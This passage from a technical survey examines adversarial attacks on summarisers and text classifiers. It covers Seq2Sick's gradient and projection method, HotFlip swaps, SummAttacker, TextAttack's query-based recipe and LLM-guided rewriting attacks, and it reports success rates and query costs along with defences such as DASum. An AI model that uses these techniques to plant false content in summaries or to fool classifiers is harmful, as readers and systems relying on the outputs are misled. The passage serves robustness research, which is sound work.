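$$\delta^{r+1} = \text{Prox}_{\eta\lambda_1}\big(\delta^r - \eta \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta^r)\big)$$

$\text{Prox}$ is the shrinkage rule, here with threshold $\eta\lambda_1$. *Group lasso based selection for high-dimensional mediation analysis* (2024) uses this order for a statistical problem with the same kind of penalty. Unlike that problem, Seq2Sick involves a vocabulary, so it has to add a projection after the shrinkage.

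### When the nearest-embedding penalty can act

Algorithm 1 also has no line for the third term of the objective, the distance to the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues added this penalty because the attack often drifted into regions with few or no embeddings, where even the nearest word was far away. The penalty's gradient takes little computation because it depends only on the nearest word.

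But the constraint allows only real words, and the distance from a real word to the nearest real word is zero. The third term is therefore zero for every document that satisfies the constraint, so it can't make one such document score better than another. It can only affect how the attack reaches a document, by influencing the search between projections.

If the attack projects after every step, the penalty still has almost no effect, because the attack computes its gradient at real words, where the penalty is already at its minimum. Applying the penalty just before the projection wouldn't help either. It would pull the point (6.2, 2.6) straight towards "postpones", which is already the nearest word, so the projection would choose the same word.

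The penalty could make a difference if the attack took several gradient steps between projections. Progress on a word such as "match" could then accumulate over those steps instead of being lost after each one. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the effect depends on how far the embedding has moved. Near the start, the nearest real word is the original, so the third term and group lasso both pull the embedding back. Once the embedding is more than halfway along a straight line to a new word, the third term pulls it forward exactly as hard as group lasso pulls it back, so the two cancel and only the attack loss affects its next move.

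Cheng and colleagues say the penalty improved the success rate. If it did, their program must have applied it in a way that Algorithm 1 does not show, perhaps by projecting less often.

### The cost of an iteration

One backward pass through the summariser gives the gradients for all the words in the document, so the attack evaluates every position at once. Trying every word of a 50,000-word vocabulary at every position of a 30-word sentence would instead take 1.5 million runs of the summariser to choose a single replacement.

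Cheng and colleagues identify the projection as the bottleneck. For the same sentence and vocabulary, a direct search computes 1.5 million distances per iteration. With 300 numbers per embedding, each distance takes 300 subtractions and 300 multiplications. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The earlier attack on classifiers searched GloVe, a public collection of embeddings for millions of words. With two million words, each iteration would compute 60 million distances. Seq2Sick searches only the summariser's own input vocabulary, which is much smaller and contains only words that the summariser accepts as input.

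Cheng and colleagues also suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster because it examines only part of the vocabulary. It sometimes misses the nearest word, and the attack then uses a different replacement from the one exact projection would give.

TextAttack's black-box version of Seq2Sick avoids this drawback because it replaces gradients, group lasso and projection with a greedy search. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure how well the method in Cheng and colleagues' paper works.

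## What Seq2Sick achieved in its experiments

Cheng and colleagues attacked a summariser that is tiny by current standards. Its encoder and decoder were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use learned gates to control how much of the old hidden state they keep at each word. The summariser had two layers with 500 hidden units, and the researchers trained it on 380,000 pairs of sentences and headlines from Gigaword. Although the paper's equations pass only the last hidden state to the decoder, the decoder in the experiments also used attention.

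Seq2Sick tested its attack on 1,000 inputs from Gigaword, 624 from DUC-2003 and 500 from DUC-2004. It tried both GloVe embeddings and embeddings learned from scratch, but its results tables do not separate the two.

### Success rates and words changed

For the keyword attacks, Cheng and colleagues chose keywords at random from the summariser's output vocabulary, leaving out words such as "a" and "the". They judged whether the non-overlapping attack succeeded position by position.

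| Goal | Success, Gigaword | Success, DUC-2003 | Success, DUC-2004 | Words changed, Gigaword | Words changed, DUC-2003 | Words changed, DUC-2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 86.0% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 2.17 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.04 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 4.96 | 5.57 | 5.1 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 38.3% | 37.4% | 8.86 | 9.35 | 9.3 |

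Seq2Sick almost always got one random keyword into the summary, and usually got two in. Its success rate fell sharply with three, possibly because a headline of about eight words has little room for three unrelated keywords. It placed three keywords in 69.6% of cases when attacking a translation model, whose outputs are much longer.

Cheng and colleagues write in the abstract that they get the desired outputs "by changing less than 3 words". That is true of the first two rows of the table but not of the other two. In a 30-word Gigaword sentence, the non-overlapping and one-keyword attacks change about 7% of the words, the two-keyword attack 17% and the three-keyword attack 30%. The shares are similar for DUC sentences, which average 36 words, at 6% to 8% for the two easier goals, 14% to 15% for two keywords and 26% for three. The non-overlapping attack on the translation model also changed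 more than three words, averaging 3.5.

Seq2Sick has no fixed limit on how many words it changes, so it can change many words in a difficult sentence. Even with one target keyword, it changed 2.04 words on average, about twice the limit that Chen and colleagues later set for single sentences.

Cheng and colleagues also report BLEU scores between the original and altered inputs, and take the high ones as evidence that the two are very similar. These scores add almost nothing to the counts of changed words. If an attacker replaces two words in a 30-word sentence, far from each other and from the ends, 28 of the 30 words remain, along with 25 of 29 pairs, 22 of 28 triples and 19 of 27 four-word sequences. That gives a BLEU score of 0.82 whatever the new words are. The reported Gigaword scores are close to this, at 0.828 for the non-overlapping attack and 0.801 for the one-keyword attack. Replacing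 five scattered words gives 0.51, close to the 0.523 reported for the two-keyword attack, which changed 4.96 words on average.

### The component the attack can't do without

An early version of the paper includes an ablation, which tests how much each part of a method contributes. It covers projection onto real words, group lasso and the penalty on distance from the nearest word. Only projection was indispensable. Without it, the keyword attack failed every time, whereas the full method succeeded 43.0% of the time even with three keywords.

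### The "police arrest" examples

Cheng and colleagues give several examples of the keyword attack using the keywords "police" and "arrest". One source document begins "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages" and then quotes Red Cross officials. The original summary was "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages".

The attack changed two of the sentence's 30 words, replacing "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended". The document then began "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the summariser produced "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Both keywords appear where expected, with "detectives" summarised as "police" and "apprehended" as "arrest". The output is a reasonable summary of the altered sentence, even though that sentence no longer makes sense.

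The summariser failed more clearly on a document reporting that Boris Yeltsin had stayed home, "nursing a respiratory infection". The attack replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops", and the summary changed from "yeltsin stays home after illness" to "yeltsin stays home after police arrest". The altered document doesn't mention an arrest, but the summary reads like a real headline. In a third case, the attack changed "congolese rebels" to "nordic detectives" and replaced the name of a town with the placeholder for unknown words. The resulting summary stated that Nordic police had arrested people in Congo, and included a placeholder for a two-digit number of them.

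Cheng and colleagues observe that the inserted words tend to occur alongside the keywords in the training data. They stress that the attack doesn't simply put the keyword into the source document, but sometimes it does. In an example from the early version's appendix, the original sentence refers to a government that Cambodia's opposition "calls illegal", and the altered sentence ends with "calls police". This attack changed six words, and its other insertions included "manhunts" and "warrant".

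### Are these models more robust than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from these results that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They compared their results with published attacks on image classifiers rather than running their own. Those attacks almost always make a classifier choose a particular wrong label, with changes to the picture too small for anyone to notice.

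Seq2Sick argues partly that a summariser has far more possible outputs than a classifier, some of which may be impossible to obtain. But forcing an exact sentence is much harder than forcing a label. The one-keyword attack is arguably closer to forcing a label, and it succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gigaword. Show-and-Fool also counts against this argument, since it usually did force a captioner to write an exact sentence.

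The paper's other argument, that people can see a changed word but not a slightly changed pixel, is better. But this advantage comes from the input being words, so it would apply equally to a text classifier with two possible labels. It also helps only if someone reads the document, and people often use a summary to avoid reading it. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that text is harder than images to alter unnoticed, but they don't show that the summariser handles altered inputs any better than a classifier does.

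### LSTMs and transformers

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's attention was at fault in the "police arrest" examples because it failed to select which words to focus on. They suggested using a transformer, the design behind BART and most later language models. Each layer of a transformer uses attention to connect every word directly to every other word, instead of passing a state from word to word.

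Seq2Sick then tried the one-keyword attack on a transformer and reports a success rate 17% lower than on the LSTM, with a BLEU score for the altered input 0.13 lower. The paper does not say whether the 17% is in percentage points or a relative fall, but since the LSTM's rate was near 100%, both give about 83%. The lower BLEU score means that the attack also had to change more of the input. However, the transformer split unusual words into subwords while the LSTM used whole words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model's design from that of its tokens.

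Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested both designs with both kinds of token. They attacked models that translate French, German and Czech into English, using gradients to choose three replacements per sentence. One attack could use any replacement, another only the ten nearest neighbours of each original word, and another only misspellings made by swapping or repeating letters. They measured the damage as the percentage fall in chrF, which scores the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Averaged over the three languages, the falls were:

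| Allowed replacements | LSTM, whole words | Transformer, whole words | LSTM, subwords | Transformer, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 25.5 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 15.3 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| Misspellings | 24.2 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 17.7 |

The transformers did worse than the LSTMs with nearest-neighbour replacements and slightly better with the other two kinds. Some of the nearest-neighbour difference may arise because each model has its own embeddings and therefore its own neighbours, and in most cases the transformer's neighbours changed the source sentence a little more. But with whole words in French, the transformer lost more than the LSTM even though its source sentences had changed slightly less.

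A difference between the two attacks may explain why these results seem to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Seq2Sick can replace a word with a distant one, such as "korea" with "detectives". This makes it more like the attack that allows any replacement, where Michel and colleagues also found the transformers slightly more robust.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, ran a modified Seq2Sick against an LSTM and a transformer that translated English into Chinese. The goal was to remove the correct translation of a chosen word from the output without altering that word in the source. The attack succeeded in 57.68% of cases on the LSTM and 47.19% on the transformer, changing about 14% of the tokens in each. The transformer was again harder to attack, but it was also the better translator, with a BLEU score of 38.66 against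 27.49. Its advantage might come from its translation quality and have little to do with its design.

Wu and colleagues also tried Seq2Sick's original goal of inserting a keyword into the transformer's output, and succeeded in 59.17% of cases. In 44.22% of those successes, the attack had added an English word that the Chinese keyword correctly translates, much as it added "detectives" to get "police". If those cases are not counted as successes, the success rate is about 33%.

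Seq2Sick's success on transformers also varies with the language and the criterion. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran it on transformer translation models, with far more success in French than in German. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) adapted Seq2Sick to lower the quality of the whole translation, counting an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half. The adapted attack succeeded in 24% to 36% of cases across two families of transformers and three target languages. It changed one sentence about Oregon "enlisting 5,000 drivers in the country's biggest experiment" into one about something "chooseing Games comments in the country's great developer". The meaning of the input changed so much that even a correct translation should be different.

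### Seq2Sick and current language models

Because Seq2Sick needs gradients, outsiders can run it directly only on models whose weights are public. The 2024 revision of *LLMEffiChecker* (2022) used it as a baseline on three such models, Flan-T5-small, LaMini-GPT-124M and CodeGen-350M, which complete sentences or write code. The largest has 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size.

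The researchers wanted to slow the models down by making them write more. With one changed word or character, Seq2Sick lengthened the output of the three models by 7%, 22% and 5% on average, while the best white-box version of the researchers' own attack lengthened it by 1,210%, 369% and 182%. This is a poor test of Seq2Sick, because its losses don't reward longer outputs. The researchers also reimplemented Seq2Sick from its published description, and the algorithm printed there does not work as written. They did not measure whether Seq2Sick could insert keywords or change what the models wrote about.

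The success rates from 2018 therefore can't be used as estimates for a current summariser. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) gives some indication of how sensitivity to wording has changed. It compares several summarisers on slightly altered documents and finds that GPT-3.5 and Gemini are more robust than BART, T5 and Pegasus, although replacing characters with homoglyphs (lookalike characters) still affected both.

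Newer models still have the weakness in some form. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that reworded questions, in ways meant to keep their meaning, until models gave answers unfaithful to the source material. The success rate, which counts only questions the model had answered correctly before the rewording, was 10% for gpt-5-chat in one test and 70% for gpt-5-mini in another. The paper found no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance. The attacks changed only the questions, so they don't measure how easily changing a word in an article would alter its summary.

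## Replacing one word at a time, with and without gradients

Seq2Sick moves the embeddings of a document's words and then looks for real words near the new points. An attacker can instead start from a list of real words and use the gradient to estimate how each would change the loss. Every candidate is already a word, so the attack doesn't lose progress by rounding embeddings to real words.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

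*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for a classifier that reads news stories character by character. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the township of Soweto switched the label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ turns one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is therefore the difference between two entries of the gradient:

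$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give all these entries, so the attacker can compare every replacement at every position. Michel and colleagues write the same estimate for words, using embeddings:

$$\Delta L \approx (\hat{w} - w_i) \cdot \nabla_{w_i} L$$

Here $w_i$ is the embedding of the word at position $i$ and $\hat{w}$ is the embedding of its replacement. The estimate is first-order, meaning it uses the slope of the loss at the original word and assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the new one. With their vocabulary of 40,000 words, a 30-word sentence has 1.2 million possible swaps. A single matrix multiplication scores them all and takes no more computation than the logits do.

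The earlier example "rain delays match" shows how this differs from Seq2Sick. The attacker wants the loss to fall, and the direction of steepest descent for "delays", whose embedding is at (5, 1), was (1.8, 2.4). The dot product of that vector with the change in the embedding gives the predicted fall in the loss. The last column assumes that the true loss is curved, so the fall from each swap is smaller than predicted, and the difference is 0.4 times the squared distance between the old and new embeddings.

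| Replacement for "delays" | Change in embedding | Squared distance | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "postpones" | (1, 2) | 5 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| "ruins" | (2, 3) | 13 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| "game" | (1, 7) | 50 | 18.6 | −1.4 |

Seq2Sick chose "postpones" because it was the nearest word to the moved embedding. The swap estimate gives "game" the highest score of all 18 possible swaps in the sentence, but this swap, which would produce "rain game match", would raise the loss. The best choice is "ruins".

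### When the estimate fails

"Game" gets its high score because it is far from the original word. A dot product grows with distance, so an unrestricted search tends to pick distant words, where the slope at the original word is least reliable. This is one reason Michel and colleagues consider only the ten nearest neighbours of each word. Their other reason is that close neighbours are more likely to be related in meaning, though often they are not. In the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), their unrestricted attack replaced "pourquoi" with the word for "building", and the nearest-neighbour attack with the word for "interrogate".

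The estimates for separate swaps also can't be added together, because replacing one word changes the gradient for all the others. Both groups therefore recompute the gradient after each replacement before choosing the next. Ebrahimi and colleagues keep several partly altered texts at each stage, as in beam search. With a beam of ten and three replacements, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. When they needed many altered texts for training, both groups applied the top-scoring swaps all at once, which is faster but less exact.

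Subword tokens cause another problem. Replacing a one-token word with a two-token word shifts every later token by one position, and the gradient contains no information about that shift.

An attacker can limit these errors by using the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then running the model on each one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) test 256 candidates this way at each step and keep the best 16. They also point out that GCG, a method for finding prompts that make chatbots give harmful answers, uses the same kind of gradient-guided swap as HotFlip.

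### Few synonyms to choose from

HotFlip worked far better on characters than on words. The character attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. The word attack, tested on a classifier of film reviews, ruled out function words and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two replacements, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

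In one of the 41, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review made the classifier's answer wrong. But a strict similarity rule leaves few candidate words, and even a perfect estimate can't find a damaging word that isn't among them. An attack on a summariser therefore depends heavily on where its candidates come from.

### How SummAttacker chooses a word

SummAttacker, which Chen and colleagues used to attack BART and other summarisers, uses a language model to propose replacement words. It follows BERT-Attack, a 2020 attack on classifiers that used the language model BERT in the same way.

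SummAttacker first chooses which word to replace. While BART generates a summary, it gives each input token an attention weight at every step. SummAttacker picks the word containing the token with the highest weight over all the steps. It skips the names of people and places, since replacing those would change the facts.

BART, used as a general language model, then predicts which words could fill the chosen position, and SummAttacker keeps the ten most likely. If the original word consists of several tokens, SummAttacker combines the predictions for each token and keeps the ten combinations that the language model scores as most natural. It also removes function words and uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which often fit a sentence as well as synonyms do.

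Finally, the gradient decides among the remaining candidates:

$$w' = \arg\max_{w} \; \cos\big(e(w) - e(w_i),\; -\nabla_{e(w_i)} \log P(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $e(w)$ is the embedding of a candidate and $y$ is the summary the model should give. The attack picks the candidate whose embedding is most closely aligned with the direction that makes this summary less probable.

HotFlip's dot product increases with distance, but the cosine depends only on direction. In the "delays" example, the cosine is 0.98 for "postpones", almost 1 for "ruins" and 0.88 for "game", so the cosine rule would choose "ruins". This rule has the opposite weakness, because it can choose a replacement in exactly the right direction whose embedding is so close to the original that the swap hardly affects the summariser. As Chen and colleagues describe it, SummAttacker does not run the summariser on the candidates to check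 their effect.

The loss also affects which parts of the summary the attack targets. If the model gives a summary word probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to that word's logit is $1-p$, so SummAttacker's gradient comes mostly from words to which the model already gave low probability. Michel and colleagues instead maximise the sum of $\log(1-p)$ over the output words, where the slope has size $p$. Their attack therefore concentrates on words that are still likely, and words it has already made improbable contribute little to the gradient, much like with Seq2Sick's hinge loss.

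### What one word did to the scores

Chen and colleagues attacked their own summariser and four others: BART; ProphetNet, which learns to predict several words ahead; R3F, which adds noise during training to make a model more stable; and SSTIA, which mixes likely alternative words into the decoder's training input.

Changing one word per sentence in Gigaword lowered SSTIA's ROUGE-1 score by 4.01 points. On CNN/DailyMail, changing 5% of the tokens lowered R3F's average ROUGE score by 7.33 points. The scores under attack imply unattacked scores of about 40.6 and 35.7, so SSTIA lost about a tenth of its score and R3F about a fifth. ROUGE compares the summaries with human-written references. A drop in the average score does not show whether the attack ruined a few summaries or slightly damaged many.

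Chen and colleagues conclude that summarisers of short documents are more vulnerable, because each word matters more when there are fewer of them. SSTIA lost 4.01 ROUGE points on Gigaword sentences when one word was changed, while R3F lost 7.33 points on longer texts when about 35 words were changed. The loss per changed word was therefore much larger for the short texts, but the loss relative to the share of text changed depends on how long a Gigaword sentence is. Chen and colleagues put it at 70 words, so one word is about 1% of the text and the short texts still lost much more. Rush and colleagues put it at 31 words, which raises the share to about 3% and makes the two losses similar. The two figures also come from different models and different versions of ROUGE, so they don't establish whether summarisers of short documents are more vulnerable.

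Some failures seem to happen because the model doesn't know a word well. When the attack replaced "attorney" with "barrister", BART wrote that a defendant had rejected "defense barris", which isn't a word. Chen and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the summary got worse and found that the replacements were on average four times rarer than the original words. When the summary contained an unexpected word, that word had often appeared with the replacement in the training data, as "gop" had appeared with "party".

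This fits the "police arrest" examples from Seq2Sick, where the inserted words also tended to appear with the keywords in the training data. The rarity figure is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues do not compare it with the figure for replacements that did not damage the summary. If an attack starts from common words, most of its replacements will be rarer whether or not they damage the summary.

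### Training on altered documents

Chen and colleagues used these findings to build DASum, a version of BART with two additions to its training. The simpler addition is training on documents altered by SummAttacker, paired with the reference summaries of the originals. The researchers also added typing and spelling errors.

DASum's other addition is to the decoder, where the effects of an altered word can build up from one summary word to the next. During training, a decoder normally receives the correct previous word. DASum also computes a blend of the words the model considered likely, weighted by their probabilities. In the earlier three-word example, the blend would be 72% "terrorism", 27% "terror" and 1% "sunday". At a randomly chosen decoder layer, DASum mixes the hidden state for the correct word with the one for the blend, in a ratio of 7 to 3. This exposes the decoder to slightly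 wrong internal states like those an attack might cause. For CNN/DailyMail, the researchers used a setting that sharpens the probabilities, which would make the blend in this example almost entirely "terrorism". Another loss term penalises differences between the model's predictions with and without these alterations.

Under attack by SummAttacker, the five models had these ROUGE-1 scores:

| Model | Gigaword, one word changed | CNN/DailyMail, 5% of tokens changed |
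|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 36.45 |
| ProphetNet | 35.56 | 36.98 |
| R3F | 35.69 | 37.28 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 37.49 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 42.17 |

DASum did best on both datasets, with a larger lead on the long articles. Removing the altered documents from its training lowered its Gigaword score to 36.71, while removing the changes to the decoder lowered it only to 37.36. The altered documents therefore contributed more, but they also give DASum an advantage in a test that uses the same attack. Chen and colleagues also tested it on misspelled input, where it again did best, but its training had included that kind of error too. They did not test it against Seq2Sick or any other attack that was absent from its training.

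Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, avoid the search for words altogether. Their method alters the encoder's output, the list of numbers that the decoder receives, by a single step in the direction that most increases the loss:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every number in the encoder's output moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. During training, the model learns to write the reference summary from these altered numbers.

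Gupta and colleagues designed AdvSumm to reduce bias. In one test, they used articles in which a person's name had been replaced with one typical of another country, and counted how often the summary stated a nationality that conflicted with the article. AdvSumm reduced this rate from 5.61% to 1.76% for BART, and from 0.76% to 0.72% for Flan-T5, another encoder-decoder model. The test resembles an attack that replaces a name, which SummAttacker does not allow, but they did not measure resistance to an attacker who searches for damaging words.

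Gupta and colleagues say their method reduces bias "without compromising summarization quality", but BART's ROUGE-1 score on XSum fell from 43.45 to 40.02. That is nearly as much as SSTIA lost on Gigaword when SummAttacker changed a word. The loss grows with the method's strength, $\epsilon$. In a test on political news with Flan-T5, ROUGE-1 was 44.81 without the method, 41.07 with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and 14.52 with $\epsilon$ at 0.1. The method also needs a separate encoder, so Gupta and colleagues leave extending it to most current language models for future work.

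Experiments on other kinds of model suggest that training on altered text protects better against word replacement than training with shifted embeddings, the numbers that represent text inside the model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier with noise in its character embeddings, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98% to 87%. Training on texts with real character swaps reduced it to 69%. Tamber and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. HotFlip-style swaps succeeded against 95.3% of answers before any protective training, 92.7% after training with shifted embeddings and 68.3% after training on real swaps.

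Neither kind of training helped much when the attacker took replacements from a language model, as SummAttacker does. Those attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time, although training on real swaps raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 76. These rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps, many more than in any attack on a summariser described here.

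### Seq2Sick without gradients

An attacker who can only read a model's summaries has no attention weights or gradients. For this situation, TextAttack offers a version of Seq2Sick that its own code describes as a "greedy re-implementation". It aims for the non-overlapping goal and proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the summariser and record how much closer the summary comes to the goal.
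2. Rank the words by this effect.
3. Take the top word, propose up to 50 replacements and run the summariser on each one.
4. Keep the best replacement if it improves the score, then go on to the next word in the ranking.
5. Stop when the attack reaches its goal or runs out of permitted changes.

The attack skips function words and changes each word at most once. Its ranking method comes from TextFooler, a 2019 attack on classifiers. The ranking serves the same purpose as attention in SummAttacker, but it directly measures the effect of hiding a word. The placeholder that hides the word can itself disrupt the summariser, particularly if the model uses a different symbol for unknown words and processes this one as ordinary text.

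The replacements come from a table of GloVe embeddings adjusted for synonym search, which is separate from the summariser's own embeddings. TextAttack normally takes 15 neighbours from this table, but the Seq2Sick recipe takes 50 and sets no minimum similarity, so the more distant ones may be only loosely related to the original word. A word that isn't in the table gets no replacements, so the attack can't change many unusual names and misspellings, even if the summary depends on them.

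A cap of 30 on the edit distance limits the total change. TextAttack defines this distance as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. By default, it compares the altered text with the original, so the cap applies to the whole document. Changing "close" to "shut" takes five edits and changing "repairs" to "renovations" takes six, so the cap allows five or six such replacements, which is nearly a fifth of the words in a 30-word sentence but less than 1% of a 700-word article. The cap also favours replacements that are spelled like the original, whether or not they mean the same.

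This recipe has the same goal as the method of Cheng and colleagues but little else in common with it. It probes the model only by trial and error, takes its candidates from an outside list instead of the summariser's own vocabulary, and sets a fixed limit on changes instead of a penalty. Because it never revisits a word, it can also miss combinations that the original method might find by changing several words at once.

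### Counting the queries

Each run of the summariser counts as one query. In the harbour bridge example, nine of the 15 words were not function words. If the share is the same in longer texts, the recipe can change 18 words in a 30-word sentence and 420 in a 700-word article.

| Queries | 30-word sentence | 700-word article |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking the words | 18 | 420 |
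| Trying replacements, at most | 900 | 21,000 |
| Total, at most | 919 | 21,421 |

The real number is usually lower. If each of the first five words in the ranking gets a replacement that uses six edits, the cap allows no more replacements and the attack ends after about 250 trials. The totals are then 269 queries for the sentence and 671 for the article, and most of the article's queries now come from the ranking. The worst case occurs when most words have no replacement that improves the score, so the attack goes through the whole list without using up its edits.

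A gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass for each word it replaces, regardless of the text's length.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, report that TextFooler in practice needs an average of 110 queries to attack classifiers on film reviews of about 20 words, and 733 on reviews of about 215 words. Each query takes longer with a summariser, because a classifier gives its answer after one pass while a summariser produces its output token by token, and a CNN/DailyMail summary has more than 50 words. At one second per summary, the worst case for a 700-word article would take almost six hours.

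Gupta and colleagues call repeated querying "infeasible" for models that generate text, and give this as a reason for altering the encoder's output instead. This claim is too strong for a single attack, since 269 queries are practical. The claim is more convincing for training, which would need a new search for each of thousands of documents.

### How much the gradient helps

Gradients save the most work when there are many possible replacements. SummAttacker uses the gradient to choose among at most ten candidates, and an attacker without gradients could run the summariser on all ten. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) compared search methods within TextAttack, including its own algorithm, which approximated gradients from a model's outputs. The algorithm gave no improvement when strict rules limited the replacements, and helped slightly without those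 rules, when the attacker had more to choose from.

Tamber and colleagues compared HotFlip-style swaps, which use gradients, with swaps suggested by a language model. They attacked three kinds of model that score texts, editing an irrelevant or inferior text until it outscored a better one, without having to preserve its meaning. The gradient-based swaps needed fewer steps against retrievers, which find documents for a search engine (16 on average, compared with 34), and against rerankers, which put the found documents in order (62 compared with 88). The language model's suggestions needed fewer steps against reward models (49 compared with 94). Tamber and colleagues chose scoring models partly because success is easy to define for them, whereas a model that writes freely can go wrong in many ways.

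### Searching with fewer queries

Recent research on black-box word search mostly concerns classifiers. Many of these attacks assume that the attacker sees only the label, not the probabilities. This makes it hard to rank words, because hiding a single word rarely changes the label.

LBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, first replaces words with random synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong label, then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the label wrong. After that, it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym. Before querying the classifier, it estimates how promising the proposal is from the new text's fluency, its similarity to the original and how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far. It usually rejects unpromising proposals without a query. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to a position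 it has already changed.

The researchers tested budgets of 50 to 1,000 queries. With 400 queries on the longer film reviews, LBA fooled a BERT classifier in 87% of cases and changed 4.2% of the words. The best rival method with access only to labels changed 14.1%. Against a version of GPT-4o acting as a classifier, LBA had a 72% success rate on short reviews with 50 queries, but it had to change a fifth of the words, or about four in a 20-word review. SummAttacker's budget allows a much smaller share.

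*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents another attack that doesn't need the model's probabilities. The attacker asks the language model how confident it is in its answer and uses the reply to guide the word replacements. One simpler baseline instructs the model to replace words with synonyms itself, checks whether the new text fools the model, and tries up to 20 times. The goal was again a wrong label.

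Neither study attacked a summariser, and the methods would need changes to work on one. LBA starts from a clear failure, a wrong label, but a summary can change in many ways without being wrong. But a summary also gives an attacker more information than a label does. If hiding a word in the input removes two words from a six-word summary, the attacker learns that the hidden word matters without seeing any probabilities.

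*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to language models that review scientific papers. This task is closer to summarisation because the model has to read a long document and assess it as a whole. It still differs from summarising, since a review contains judgements that the paper does not.

### Letting a language model guide the changes

A language model can also plan the changes instead of supplying a list of synonyms. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses several models in a loop. One explains why the target classified a text as it did, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. A fourth checks that the result is similar enough to the original. If the rewrite fails, the next round uses an explanation of the failure, and the loop runs for at most eight rounds.

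They tested this only on classification tasks such as detecting spam and false news. The success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 47% to 97% depending on the dataset, and the attack cost about seven cents per text. An earlier attack that asked a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without such guidance succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases. Sultana and colleagues take this as a sign that minor changes no longer mislead current models easily. However, they used a language model to check whether the meaning was preserved, and when that model was Llama-3-70B, a simpler version of the attack often passed the check with texts that kept only fragments of the original.

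Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, limited their attack to ten queries and gave it only true-or-false verdicts as feedback. They targeted fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and then judge it, which is also a form of classification. Rewriting the whole claim succeeded in 20% to 40% of cases against three systems built on language models, while word-level and character-level attacks, including TextFooler, succeeded in at most 3.9%.

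The comparison is uneven, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. The older attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checking systems did not provide, so the researchers ran them on substitute models. The results do show that most of the new attack's success came from rewriting whole sentences. When the researchers removed the part that refined the instructions after each failure, the attack still succeeded in 15% to 36% of cases.

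## Paraphrasing, reordering and disguising sentences

Changing one word usually affects the summary of a long document less than that of a single sentence. A 700-word article often states its main facts more than once, so a summariser that fails to process one mention correctly can use another. In *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, Li and Liu (2023) argue that modern summarisers rely on the relationships between sentences, which a single substitution barely disturbs, so they replace whole sentences.

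This also leaves the attacker with fewer places to search. The average XSum article has 19 sentences, so testing them all takes 19 runs of the summariser, compared with 420 for ranking the words of a 700-word article. But there are far more ways to reword a sentence than to replace a word. Li and Liu accept a paraphrasing model's output without searching through the alternatives.

### Ranking sentences by deleting them

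Li and Liu delete each sentence in turn, summarise what is left and compare the ROUGE scores:

$$G_i = R(F(D_i)) - R(F(D_0))$$

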